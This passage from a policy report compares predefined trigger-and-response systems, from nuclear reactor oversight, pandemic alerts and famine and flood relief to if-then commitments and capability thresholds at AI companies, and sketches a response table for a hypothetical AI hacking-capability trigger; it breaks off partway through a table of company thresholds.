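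Legal authority and money usually take longest to arrange. An official can draft a list of actions in an afternoon, but a new power to restrict releases needs legislation. Money can also determine whether anyone accepts a sensitive trigger, as it did when American states chose their unemployment triggers.

The action has to be specific, because an instruction to "take appropriate measures" postpones the decision. A useful check is whether a deputy who has never seen the file could carry out the instruction outside office hours.

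### If-then commitments

The best-known template for AI is the if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives its general form: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not ready.

In his main example, the dangerous capability is guiding someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. He specifies that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model has the capability if it gives this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

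The ideal test would give such people the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group working without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, but testers can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless substitute, or have a human expert stand in for the AI over a chat service to see where novices most need help. Most often they use question sets that are much easier than the real task, so a high score does not prove the model has the capability. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the protections become due when tests suggest the capability is near.

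The example requires two protections. The developer may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents a determined user from getting this help, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. These conditions need their own tests. For the first, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and approve the safeguards only if the attempt fails.

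If the protections are not ready, the developer should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear. This rule makes a separate deadline unnecessary and puts the burden of slow preparation on the developer, which can end the delay by building the protections. If the developer could release the model while everyone else prepared, the public would bear that burden.

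The commitment is weaker on the other parts of a complete response. When it is voluntary, the company runs the test, declares the result and judges its own protections. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he looks to outside auditors and eventually regulation. He also accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models. The clause makes it easier for companies to sign up, but they could use it in the kind of race where the protections matter most.

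There is no exit rule either, although his analysis suggests one. He notes that tight control of key materials, such as made-to-order DNA, might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. A commitment could let a developer relax its protections once such controls had proved effective.

Karnofsky argues that if-then commitments appeal both to people who expect dangerous AI soon and to people who expect it never, because the second group expects to pay for little more than testing. This seems right while models are far from the threshold, but as they approach it, the sceptics find they have agreed to something expensive, and their support may weaken. He says the approach suits a small number of distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. He is not a neutral judge of the approach, since he helped develop it, urged companies to adopt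 it, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse, who is Anthropic's president.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a graded set of predefined responses since April 2000. Its Reactor Oversight Process assigns a colour to each inspection finding and to each performance indicator that plants report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021), an earlier edition of the manual for the process, defines the colours of inspection findings by their importance for safety: green means very low, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high.

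The previous system was much closer to a dashboard. *Reactor Oversight Process*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that the NRC used to rate each reactor about once every two years and put poor performers on a watch list, but this led to little except observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on that list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

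Now a table called the Action Matrix fixes the regulator's next step. In the edition that took effect in May 2026, the NRC (2026) sorts reactors into five columns:

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, apart from white findings that the plant identified itself | Carries out routine inspections |
| 2 | One or more other white results | Inspects the plant's analysis of the causes and its corrective actions |
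| 3 | One yellow result | Inspects more widely, checks how far the problem extends, and holds a public meeting |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | Examines the plant's safety culture, records the operator's commitments in a formal letter, and considers further orders, including shutdown |
| 5 | A judgement that the NRC lacks reasonable assurance of safe operation | Orders the reactor to shut down |

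Waterford 3, a reactor in Louisiana, went through the sequence in 2025. A linkage had failed on one of its emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid goes down. Inspectors blamed inadequate maintenance instructions. On 9 April, the NRC told the operator that it was considering a white finding, and it made the finding final on 5 June in a letter titled *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2025). That put the reactor in column 2, where the matrix calls for an additional inspection. Inspectors examined how the operator had identified the problem, what the operator believed had caused it and what had been done about those causes. They finished on 25 September. By the annual assessment, Waterford was one of the 90 reactors, out of 95, in the top category, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

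The process took less than six months from the preliminary finding, and nobody had to debate whether a faulty generator deserved attention or what kind. But the grading is coarse. The NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions* lists another white finding, at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, for failing to deal with broken loudspeakers in the public address system. That finding led to the same type of inspection as Waterford's generator.

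The matrix has a stricter exit rule than unemployment benefits do. A reactor leaves column 2 only when it passes the extra inspection. If a performance indicator returns to green before then, the NRC opens a finding of the original colour to keep the reactor in column 2. However, the timing of the exit depends partly on the operator. V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina, had been under increased oversight since the third quarter of 2025 because of a badly maintained pump, but its operator did not tell the NRC that it was ready for inspection until 14 May 2026.

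The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) calculated that nearly 20% of reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous ten years in the worse columns, and concluded that the process was not effective. The NRC may have been too slow to force repairs, or its inspectors may have rightly refused to release plants that had not finished them. The figure doesn't show which, but either way the fixed steps had not brought quick recoveries at those reactors.

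Newer criticism concerns changes to the rules. Three white results in the same broad area of performance used to move a reactor to column 3. The Commission ended this in January 2026, so white results alone, however many, now move a reactor no further than column 2 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). One of the five commissioners, Crowell, voted against the change because several white findings together can indicate declining performance (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*). No reactor had reached column 3 that way since 2015, which he read as a sign that the rule might be working, though it could equally mean that the rule wasn't needed. His objection still seems reasonable, because a rule that is rarely triggered is little burden to keep.

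The Commission also stopped counting white findings that plant operators themselves identify, although it still inspects the repairs. According to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the purpose is to encourage operators to look for faults.

In March 2026, the Commission approved further changes that bring the total reduction in routine inspection hours to 38%. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cuts by citing 25 years of improving performance and the small number of problems that some inspections found. But inspections supply many of the matrix's inputs, so a reactor may now stay green either because it is safe or because nobody inspected for the problem, and its colour does not show which. The NRC has ordered a review of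 the combined effect of the changes, with a target date of December 2028. In the meantime, staff can make most further revisions without a Commission vote, according to Morgan Lewis.

### Automatic action or judgement

The NRC inspects a column 2 reactor as a matter of routine, but closes a reactor only after judging that it can no longer rely on the operator. Whoever writes predefined responses must decide which actions are automatic and which require judgement.

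Speed is the main argument for automatic action. The imagined government gave its minister two months to decide, which is half the time it takes for the length of hacking tasks AI can complete to double. An automatic rule is also more credible. A developer that believes it can't talk the minister out of a restriction has more reason to spend money on safeguards instead of lobbying. Governments have accepted automatic rules even for very disruptive measures, as Germany did in 2021 when it tied pandemic restrictions to local infection rates.

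The arguments against an automatic rule are that it acts on every false alarm and that, in circumstances nobody foresaw, it would act even when acting made things worse. For example, if the first model to reach 40 hours were also the best tool for finding flaws in hospital software, a ban on all access would leave hospitals less safe. A minister with discretion could make an exception.

How much of a response to automate depends on how easily someone can undo a mistake. A developer wrongly delayed for 30 days would lose some sales in a market where models improve monthly, but it could recover, whereas a hospital cannot undo an attack that shut down its intensive care unit. This difference justifies a short automatic delay, but a year-long ban would need someone to review the particular case.

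One way to combine a predefined response with discretion is to set a default action that stands unless someone overrides it. The NRC treats its matrix this way. Under the 2021 manual, a regional office that wants a stricter or milder response than the matrix prescribes must write a memorandum describing the plant's problems, the prescribed step, the alternative and the reasons for it. The head of the reactor office must agree, and the agency's top staff official must approve. That official informs the Commission, and the NRC publishes the memorandum. Staff then examine what caused the departure and whether the guidance should change.

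European bank regulators could also depart from the Basel guide on capital buffers if they gave reasons, and the guide barely influenced them. The two systems differ in many ways, but it probably matters that an NRC regional office needs permission from above to depart from the rule, while a bank regulator that doesn't want to raise the buffer can exempt itself.

Another arrangement starts the action automatically and ends it after a fixed period unless an official renews it. The response to a false alarm then ends without anyone having to act, but an official who wants to avoid trouble can also let a necessary protection lapse. If the action instead continues until someone lifts it, doing nothing keeps the protection in place but may prolong a mistake. Because officials often put off unpopular precautions, this second version is safer where a missed signal would be much worse than a false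 alarm.

The rule should also cover what happens during an appeal. A reactor operator can contest a finding, but the NRC keeps counting it until the appeal succeeds. If an AI developer could suspend a restriction by filing an appeal, the date the restriction took effect would depend on how quickly the courts ruled.

### Exchanging plans beforehand

Even a well-written government response can conflict with what other organizations do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' policies control each company's own releases fairly well but leave open how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments would act together if prevention failed. For example, a cyber agency might plan to use a new model to find flaws in hospital software, while the cloud provider that runs the model plans to cut off all access to it in an emergency.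 Each plan is sensible on its own, but the agency couldn't carry out its plan once the provider cut off access.

Mengesha proposes that these organisations share their if-then plans with one another in advance, through a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write a set of crisis scenarios. Each organisation would then file a dated plan in a standard format, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had committed. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and clashes, and test them in exercises. Outsiders could see the scenarios, but access to the plans could be limited to the participants.

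The case for the registry rests partly on climate change experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know the exact threshold. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what the other players would do, and expects organisations to prepare more if they can see one another's plans. The experiments support the registry only in part, because exchanging plans would reduce doubt about others' intentions but not uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

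Companies also have reasons not to take part. A published trigger leaves them somewhat less room to bargain with regulators and rivals than a vague policy does. False alarms would add to the pressure to relax the rules. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Participants could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

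He acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, that companies might steer the choice of scenarios, and that rivalry between states rules out a global registry for now. He would start with single countries, pairs of allies or particular industries, and argues that an imperfect arrangement soon is better than a perfect one later. This argument is persuasive for the exchange itself, which needs little more than scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The rewards and bonds are harder to justify at this stage, because they require someone to grade plans that no crisis has tested. A purely voluntary registry would also tend to attract careful organisations and miss the ones whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

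### A response table for the hacking trigger

The imagined government can now write its own plan, with three levels set at 20, 40 and 80 hours of skilled human work. The head of its testing institute declares when each level is crossed, and the deadlines run from that declaration.

| | 20 hours | 40 hours | 80 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the cyber agency | Technology minister | Prime minister |
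| Deadline | 7 days | 14 days for the restriction, three months for hospital upgrades | 24 hours |
| Action | Warn hospitals, banks and power companies of likely attacks; test new models monthly | Restrict the model to vetted security teams; pay for hospital upgrades | Bar all use outside the developer; require stronger security for the weights |
| Authority and money | Existing powers and budget | A new law on releases; a fund that parliament has already approved | An emergency clause in the same law |
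| Override | None | Prime minister, with published reasons, for at most 60 days | None for 30 days, then the cabinet, with published reasons |
| Exit rule | Nine in ten of the warned organisations have fixed the listed flaws | The model fails 60 out of 60 attacks on upgraded practice networks, or a corrected measurement is below 25 hours | Outside experts fail to break the developer's safeguards, or a repeat measurement is below 50 hours; the 40-hour response then applies |

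Each level includes the actions of the levels below it, because a single new model could go straight from 18 hours to 90. The government reviews the table every six months, or sooner if the estimated doubling time changes by more than a month.

The deadline is shortest at 80 hours because that level leaves the least time before the 160-hour danger level. With a doubling every four months, the best models would reach 160 hours a year after passing 20 hours, eight months after passing 40 and four months after passing 80. Even with monthly testing, officials may wait up to two months for a confirmed result. That leaves as little as two months at the 80-hour level, too little for the hospital upgrades, which therefore have to start at 40 hours. The ban at 80 hours takes effect before any debate, and a second team repeats the measurement during the 30 days without an override.

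Writing the plan in advance also saves time. Monthly tests cut the longest wait for a result from two months to one, and the 14-day deadline replaces two months of deliberation. The total delay falls from eight months to five and a half. The government could now raise the middle threshold from 40 hours to about 62 under the formula for the trigger level, but it would do better to leave it at 40 and keep the extra time as a margin for measurement errors. Because measurements can be wrong, the middle response already limits who can use the model, which gives some protection if officials place a model one level too low.

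The exit test at 40 hours is demanding, but it does not prove that hospitals are safe. A model that fails all 60 attacks could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%, and real hospitals may be less well defended than the practice networks.

The plan's largest gap is that the government can't restrict developers abroad. If one of them publishes the weights of a 40-hour model, neither the minister's restrictions nor the ban at 80 hours would work. The warnings and hospital upgrades would still help, so the government should pay for them even if it expects every domestic developer to comply.

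## Triggers in public health and disaster relief

The imagined government could not restrict AI developers abroad, and health officials face the same problem with infections that start in another country. Health and relief agencies have written many triggers, and real emergencies have tested several of them. In Somalia, 11 months passed between the first warning of a food crisis and a large increase in funding. In Bangladesh, money reached households three days after a river forecast crossed its threshold.

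### The influenza phases of 2009

When a new H1N1 influenza strain appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for how close the world was to a pandemic. The indicator was geographic spread. Phase 5 required sustained outbreaks in at least two countries in one WHO region, and Phase 6 also required them in a second region. WHO moved from Phase 3 to Phase 4 on 27 April and to Phase 5 two days later, according to the timeline in IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010). It declared Phase 6 on 11 June.

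The scale did not measure how ill the virus made people, and the vast majority of H1N1 patients did not need to go to hospital. An independent committee that reviewed the response explained in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) that planners had spent a decade preparing mainly for H5N1, a bird flu that killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. If that strain had started to spread easily, a measure of spread would have been enough, because everyone already knew the disease was deadly.

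Several advance agreements to buy vaccine, none of them signed by WHO, took effect when WHO declared Phase 6, so a moderate pandemic set off the same purchases as a severe one. These purchases were among the most expensive responses to Phase 6. Critics accused WHO of rushing the declaration to enrich manufacturers. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence, and concluded that WHO had waited until the spread in several regions was undeniable. But WHO had made the accusation easier to believe by keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret until the pandemic was over, and by editing online documents without explanation, including one that had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness".

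Tying the contracts to severity would not have worked, because a government that waited for a good estimate of severity would have ordered vaccine too late. In a study of 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those died. In August, advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, and the middle of that range was about five times the actual toll. The committee noted that severity was still very uncertain well after governments had to order vaccine.

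The committee therefore wanted WHO to keep defining a pandemic by its spread and to measure severity separately. It suggested agreeing in advance on indicators of severity, such as hospital admissions and deaths, which officials could practise using on seasonal influenza each year. A vaccine contract could then reserve doses when a virus spreads and set the final quantity once its severity is clearer, if manufacturers would accept those terms.

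The committee also criticised the scale for having more phases than distinct responses, and suggested reducing it to three phases (baseline, alert and pandemic). A phase without its own response mostly provides information rather than triggering action.

### Reporting an outbreak and declaring an emergency

The International Health Regulations are the binding rules under which countries report outbreaks to WHO. Older versions listed the diseases that countries had to report. Since 2007, officials have instead assessed any worrying event with four questions from Annex 2 of the regulations:

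1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must also notify WHO of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, regardless of the answers.

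The questions can catch a new disease, which a list can't. WHO's review committee judged them more flexible and useful than the list they replaced. But the answers depend on judgement, and a government that fears losing tourists or exports has a reason to answer no. The committee called the lack of enforceable sanctions the most important structural weakness of the regulations. Many countries also struggled to meet the requirements. Of the 128 that answered a WHO questionnaire, as few as 10% said they had fully established the capacities to detect and respond to outbreaks. In some countries, the office responsible for contacting WHO lacked the authority to do so promptly.

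Notification obliges WHO to look at an outbreak, but a wider international response usually depends on whether WHO's director-general declares a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from an expert committee. No numerical threshold triggers this declaration, and there is no deadline for it. In 2009, the director-general declared an emergency over H1N1 on the day the committee first met.

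In the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO published Guinea's report of an outbreak on 23 March 2014, and Liberia had confirmed cases by the end of that month. The director-general did not declare an emergency until 8 August, four and a half months after Guinea's report, when more than 900 people had died. The duty to notify had worked reasonably well, but nothing in the International Health Regulations forced a decision afterwards. An independent panel that WHO appointed later called the delay unjustifiable and proposed an intermediate level of alert, so that officials could raise the alarm without declaring a full emergency.

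When countries amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, they added a level above the existing international emergency. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes this "pandemic emergency" as a new warning level. It applies to an infectious disease that is already an international emergency and has spread widely, exceeded the capacity of health systems and caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid, coordinated international action. The amendments came into force in September 2025.

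The new definition corrects the main fault of the 2009 scale, because a disease's wide spread alone no longer justifies the highest alert. It does little to prevent delays like the one over Ebola, which happened at the alert level below. The director-general still decides whether the conditions are met, and WHO's recommendations to countries are still not binding.

### Germany's emergency brake

Germany tried the same threshold twice in 2021, first as a political agreement and then as a law. The indicator was the seven-day incidence, the number of newly reported COVID-19 infections per 100,000 residents over a week. In March, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed on an "emergency brake", under which regions with an incidence above 100 would tighten restrictions. Many states then departed from the agreement, according to The Local's *Is Hamburg proof that an 'emergency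 brake' can get Covid-19 cases down?*, although Hamburg followed it more closely than most.

The federal parliament responded by taking the choice away from the states. The German Federal Government's *Nationwide emergency brake passed* (2021) reports that parliament voted on 21 April for standard national measures in any district or town above 100. The measures included a night-time curfew and limits on private gatherings. They began two days after a district had been above the threshold for three days in a row, and ended after it had been below 100 for five working days in a row. Schools had to end classroom teaching at a separate threshold of 165. The scheme expired at the end of June.

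The law clearly made the rules more uniform, but its effect on infections is harder to establish. *Diverse rise of infection dynamics throughout Germany* compares weekly case numbers across states and age groups before and after 24 April, when the law's measures took effect. Before that date, the states' varied measures had slowed the weekly increase by about 50%, or about 75% in regions with stronger contact restrictions. Afterwards, infections fell throughout May in every state and age group.

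The study attributes this fall to the law, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes that spring, such as rising vaccination and warmer weather. National incidence also peaked within days of 24 April, too soon for the new measures to be the main reason, because infections take a week or more to appear in the figures. Infections also fell in states that already had similar restrictions, perhaps because consistent rules across the country helped or because infections were about to fall anyway. The finding that growth was slower under stronger restrictions before the law is better evidence that the measures worked, though regions that chose strict rules may also have had more cautious residents.

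The indicator was also useful for only a limited time. A district that tested more people found more infections, and vaccination weakened the link between infections and serious illness. In September 2021, Germany made hospital admissions its main indicator.

### The Somali famine of 2011

Forecasters predicted the Somali famine well in advance. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and FSNAU, a unit of the UN's food and agriculture agency, monitored rainfall, food prices and malnutrition there. The Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) recounts that in August 2010 FEWS NET forecast below-normal rains and warned that they could undo recent improvements in food supply. In March 2011, several agencies jointly warned that famine was likely if the rains from April to June failed, which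 they did, according to FSNAU and FEWS NET's *Study suggests 258,000 Somalis died due to severe food insecurity*.

Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, a study for Chatham House, counted 78 bulletins and more than 50 briefings from the two organisations between August 2010 and the declaration of famine. Funding and the amount that aid agencies requested both remained essentially flat during that time. When the UN declared famine in two regions on 20 July 2011, donors had provided $309 million towards that year's appeal for Somalia. A month later, the total was $625 million.

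The declaration of famine had become the trigger for funding, although nobody had designed it for that purpose. It was bound to come too late, because officials can confirm a famine only after many people have died. One of the criteria is that at least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the crisis killed 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, including 133,000 children under five, about one in ten of the area's children that age. There were more than 20,000 extra deaths a month from May to October 2011, which implies that the crisis killed over 50,000 people in the 11 weeks before the famine declaration.

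Somalia did not register deaths systematically, so these are estimates. Checchi and Robinson used 205 household surveys and filled the gaps with a statistical model based on conditions such as armed conflict, epidemics and how much food a day's wage could buy. They then subtracted the deaths they would have expected without the crisis. When they calculated the expected deaths in two other ways, in which they had less confidence, they got totals as low as 143,000. The figures also cover the whole emergency, and earlier aid would have prevented only some of the deaths.

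The inquiries into the delay offer several explanations. Bailey drew on interviews with 30 people from donors, aid agencies and early-warning organisations. Inside the agencies, it was often unclear who should decide on a response. Staff in the region could forward a warning to headquarters by email and feel they had done their part. Officials in donor governments worried more about wasting money on a crisis that never came than about paying too late, because others could easily trace a wasteful decision back to them.

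Bailey thought politics mattered most. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the areas where famine struck, and Western donors were determined to keep aid from reaching it. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) lists five conditions agencies need for a timely response: presence in the area, access to the people in need, enough money, enough operational capacity and legal protection. All five were seriously compromised in Somalia. The World Food Programme (WFP), the main UN agency for food aid, had left the south in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports that armed groups were taking its food. Al Shabaab then banned it from returning. Funding for southern and central Somalia halved between 2008 and 2011, and aid workers feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism laws. Agencies did not ask for more money because they thought donors would refuse.

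Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) urges governments and agencies to act on early warnings without waiting for certainty. Doing so would help with the officials' fear of wasting money, but it would not have reopened southern Somalia to the WFP. The explanations point to different remedies, and it is hard to say how much each would have achieved. Bailey wrote the Chatham House study alone and the 2013 article with Seal, so the fact that both publications say politics mattered is not independent confirmation.

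Seal and Bailey suggest funds that pay out when a warning reaches an agreed level, without a new political decision. Such a fund could have helped somewhat even in 2011, because Médecins Sans Frontières, the Red Cross and several Islamic charities could still work in areas under al Shabaab. Seal and Bailey expect donor governments to resist because they would lose control over the money.

### Paying before the flood in Bangladesh

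The UN tested a fund of this kind in Bangladesh in 2020. The Jamuna River floods every year during the monsoon, and every few years the flooding is severe. The UN's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), the plan for the scheme, set two thresholds at a single measuring station:

| Stage | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | A forecast 10 days ahead gives a more than 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days, a level expected about once in five years | Release money for preparations and select the households |
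| Activation | A forecast five days ahead puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level | Pay the households and carry out the rest of the plan |

A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent checked the forecasts twice a day and announced when either threshold had been crossed. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) had set aside $5.34 million and approved the agencies' plans and budgets beforehand, so it only had to send prewritten letters.

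The UN approved the plan on 26 June 2020, and the river crossed the readiness threshold on 4 July, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. CERF announced that the agencies had authority to spend the money within four hours, the fastest release in its history. The river crossed the activation threshold on 11 July. The WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53) to the first households on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the measuring station. After the severe flood of 2019, cash from CERF had arrived 100 days after the peak.

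The early readiness signal was often wrong. In past data, both thresholds were crossed in 40% of cases, the readiness threshold alone in 30%, and the activation threshold alone in the remaining 30%. If those are shares of all the episodes, about three in seven readiness signals were false alarms, and three in seven activations came without a readiness signal. Under the plan, a false readiness signal would use up only some money for preparations, and the fund would still pay if the activation signal came without the earlier one.

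Speed also meant that fewer people received cash. The plan was to pay 61,500 households, but the WFP paid 23,434. It had time to contract only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so households without a working bKash account got nothing. Some payments did not go out until 30 July, when the river had already peaked in many places.

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, used this restriction to measure the effect of the money. They could not assign the payments at random during an emergency, so they compared 6,803 households that were due to receive the cash with 2,235 on the same lists that missed out because they had no working bKash account. Interviewers telephoned the households 10 to 12 weeks after the payments and surveyed a smaller group again at five months.

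| Outcome | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Moved livestock to safety before the flood | 17% | 21% |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | about 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day, three months later | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction out of 10, three months later | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Households that received the money also lost fewer animals and crops. After five months, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, but adults in the households that had been paid were eating better.

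These are worthwhile effects for $53. The main doubt is whether the two groups were alike. People who keep a payment account working may be better organised, and the group that received cash had slightly more schooling. Pople and colleagues had no survey from before the flood, so they could not compare the groups' earlier income or wealth. The results were similar among households with no schooling, which is somewhat reassuring. The largest effect, on going without food, is the least certain, because it comes from the smaller survey and relies on people's memories of events five months earlier.

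The study does not show that paying before a flood is better than paying the same amount soon afterwards, because no group was paid soon afterwards. Pople and colleagues did compare households that were paid different numbers of days before their local flood peak. An extra day of lead time seemed to help with children's meals and life satisfaction, but the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the cash, because an unexpected payment may have worked as a flood warning, and only 60% of the comparison group said they had received any warning.

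The stronger argument for the scheme is that the usual aid would have taken about three months to arrive. The survey found that the comparison group was eating less around the time when that aid would normally have reached them.

### Insurance against pandemics

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility also arranged its money in advance, but it usually paid late or not at all. The bank launched it in 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic, to get money quickly to the world's poorest countries during an outbreak. Part of the money came from insurers and from investors who bought bonds. The investors earned interest but could lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the payout conditions.

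Buyers of such a bond want strict conditions that an outsider can check. The facility's conditions covered the outbreak's case and death counts, duration, geographic spread and growth rate. An independent company did the calculations, so neither the bank nor a desperate government could influence the result.

From 2018 to 2020, an Ebola epidemic in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo killed more than 2,200 people, and the insurance paid nothing. The World Bank's Michael Bennett told the journalist Strohecker that a payout required a set number of confirmed cases or deaths in more than one country. The epidemic stayed almost entirely within Congo. The condition matched the facility's purpose of covering international outbreaks, but it also meant a country could get no insurance money to stop an outbreak from crossing its border.

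The facility also had a separate cash fund with more flexible rules, which did pay for Ebola response. *World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), reports that this fund provided $18 million for a smaller outbreak in another part of Congo in mid-2018, which responders contained.

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The outbreak had met all seven insurance conditions only by 17 April, according to Meenan in *The future of pandemic financing*. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) records that the facility allocated $195.84 million on 27 April, almost three months after WHO's declaration.

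If each of the seven conditions wrongly ruled out 10% of the outbreaks that should have received money, and their errors were unrelated, together they would rule out 52% of those outbreaks. The real conditions overlapped, so the figure would be lower, but each added condition could only make a payout less likely or later.

The insurance payout was not obviously late for the poorest countries, which had reported only 4,653 COVID-19 cases by then, 0.62% of the world total. But those countries were doing little testing, and the real number of infections was probably much higher. In the facility's favor, Meenan adds that it paid out more in total than the public money invested in it.

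The facility closed in April 2021. The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* argued for improving the design instead of abandoning it, because asking donors for money after an outbreak has begun causes serious delays. The aim is sound, but it is less clear that private investors would offer affordable insurance with conditions loose enough to pay at the start of an outbreak, when false alarms are most common.

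### Why some signals led to action

The delays in these cases depended largely on what still had to happen after the signal:

| Signal | What still had to happen | Time until the response |
|---|---|---|
| WHO declares Phase 6, 2009 | Nothing; the vaccine contracts took effect | None |
| German district above 100 for three days, under the federal law | Nothing; the measures applied by law | 2 days |
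| Bangladesh river forecast crosses the activation threshold | Agencies had to send the payments | 3 days for the first households |
| German region above 100, under the March agreement | The state government had to impose the measures | Varied by state |
| WHO declares an emergency over COVID-19 | The outbreak had to meet the insurance conditions | Almost 3 months |
| WHO publishes Guinea's report of Ebola | The director-general had to declare an emergency | 4.5 months |
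| First forecast of poor rains in Somalia | Donors had to agree to pay | 11 months |

In the three fastest cases, nobody had to approve the response after the signal arrived. Signal accuracy does not explain the differences in speed, since the Somali forecasts were right and the readiness signal in Bangladesh had often been wrong. Germany is the clearest comparison because the country, indicator and threshold stayed the same and only the obligation to act changed. Even there, the law came about a month after the agreement, during a worsening wave of infections, when politicians may have been readier to act anyway.

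Agreeing on the response in advance also increases the effect of a badly chosen trigger. The 2009 vaccine contracts took effect immediately, based on a measure that left out the severity of the disease. The pandemic insurance worked exactly as written, but its rules excluded an epidemic that killed thousands.

Bangladesh was an easier case than Somalia in almost every way. The river was predictable, the government cooperated and most people could receive money by phone. A false alarm would have given poor families some extra money for food, so nobody had much reason to fear one. The sum was also small, less than a hundredth of what donors had given to Somalia by August 2011.

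The UN has since extended the approach to other countries. When a flood warning in Nepal reached its threshold in 2024, CERF released $3.4 million within six minutes, ReliefWeb reports. That November, the fund had $108.2 million in pre-arranged money, according to CERF (2024). Donors had provided about six times that amount for Somalia alone by August 2011, so relief for a crisis of that size would still depend on governments agreeing to pay after the warning.

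## Capability thresholds at AI companies

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments to strengthen protections if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Unlike the relief agencies in Bangladesh, which monitored a river, these companies test their own products and may lose sales if they declare that a product has crossed a threshold.

### What the frameworks promise

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels and stated which model capabilities would require each level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its protections.

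Anthropic's lapses in the first year were small. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late, ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one area to give the safety margin it had promised. It dealt with the missed deadline partly by allowing six months between rounds of tests, instead of three, in the next version of the policy, in October 2024.

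Twelve companies had frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven promised tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities. Only six had all nine elements that METR looked for: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi. These counts are based on the companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice.

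The thresholds for biological and chemical weapons show how the three best-known frameworks are worded. Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the other two are as METR recorded them in December 2025.

| Company | Threshold | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe | Protections at least as strong as those that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 |
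| OpenAI ("High") | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and security controls during development |
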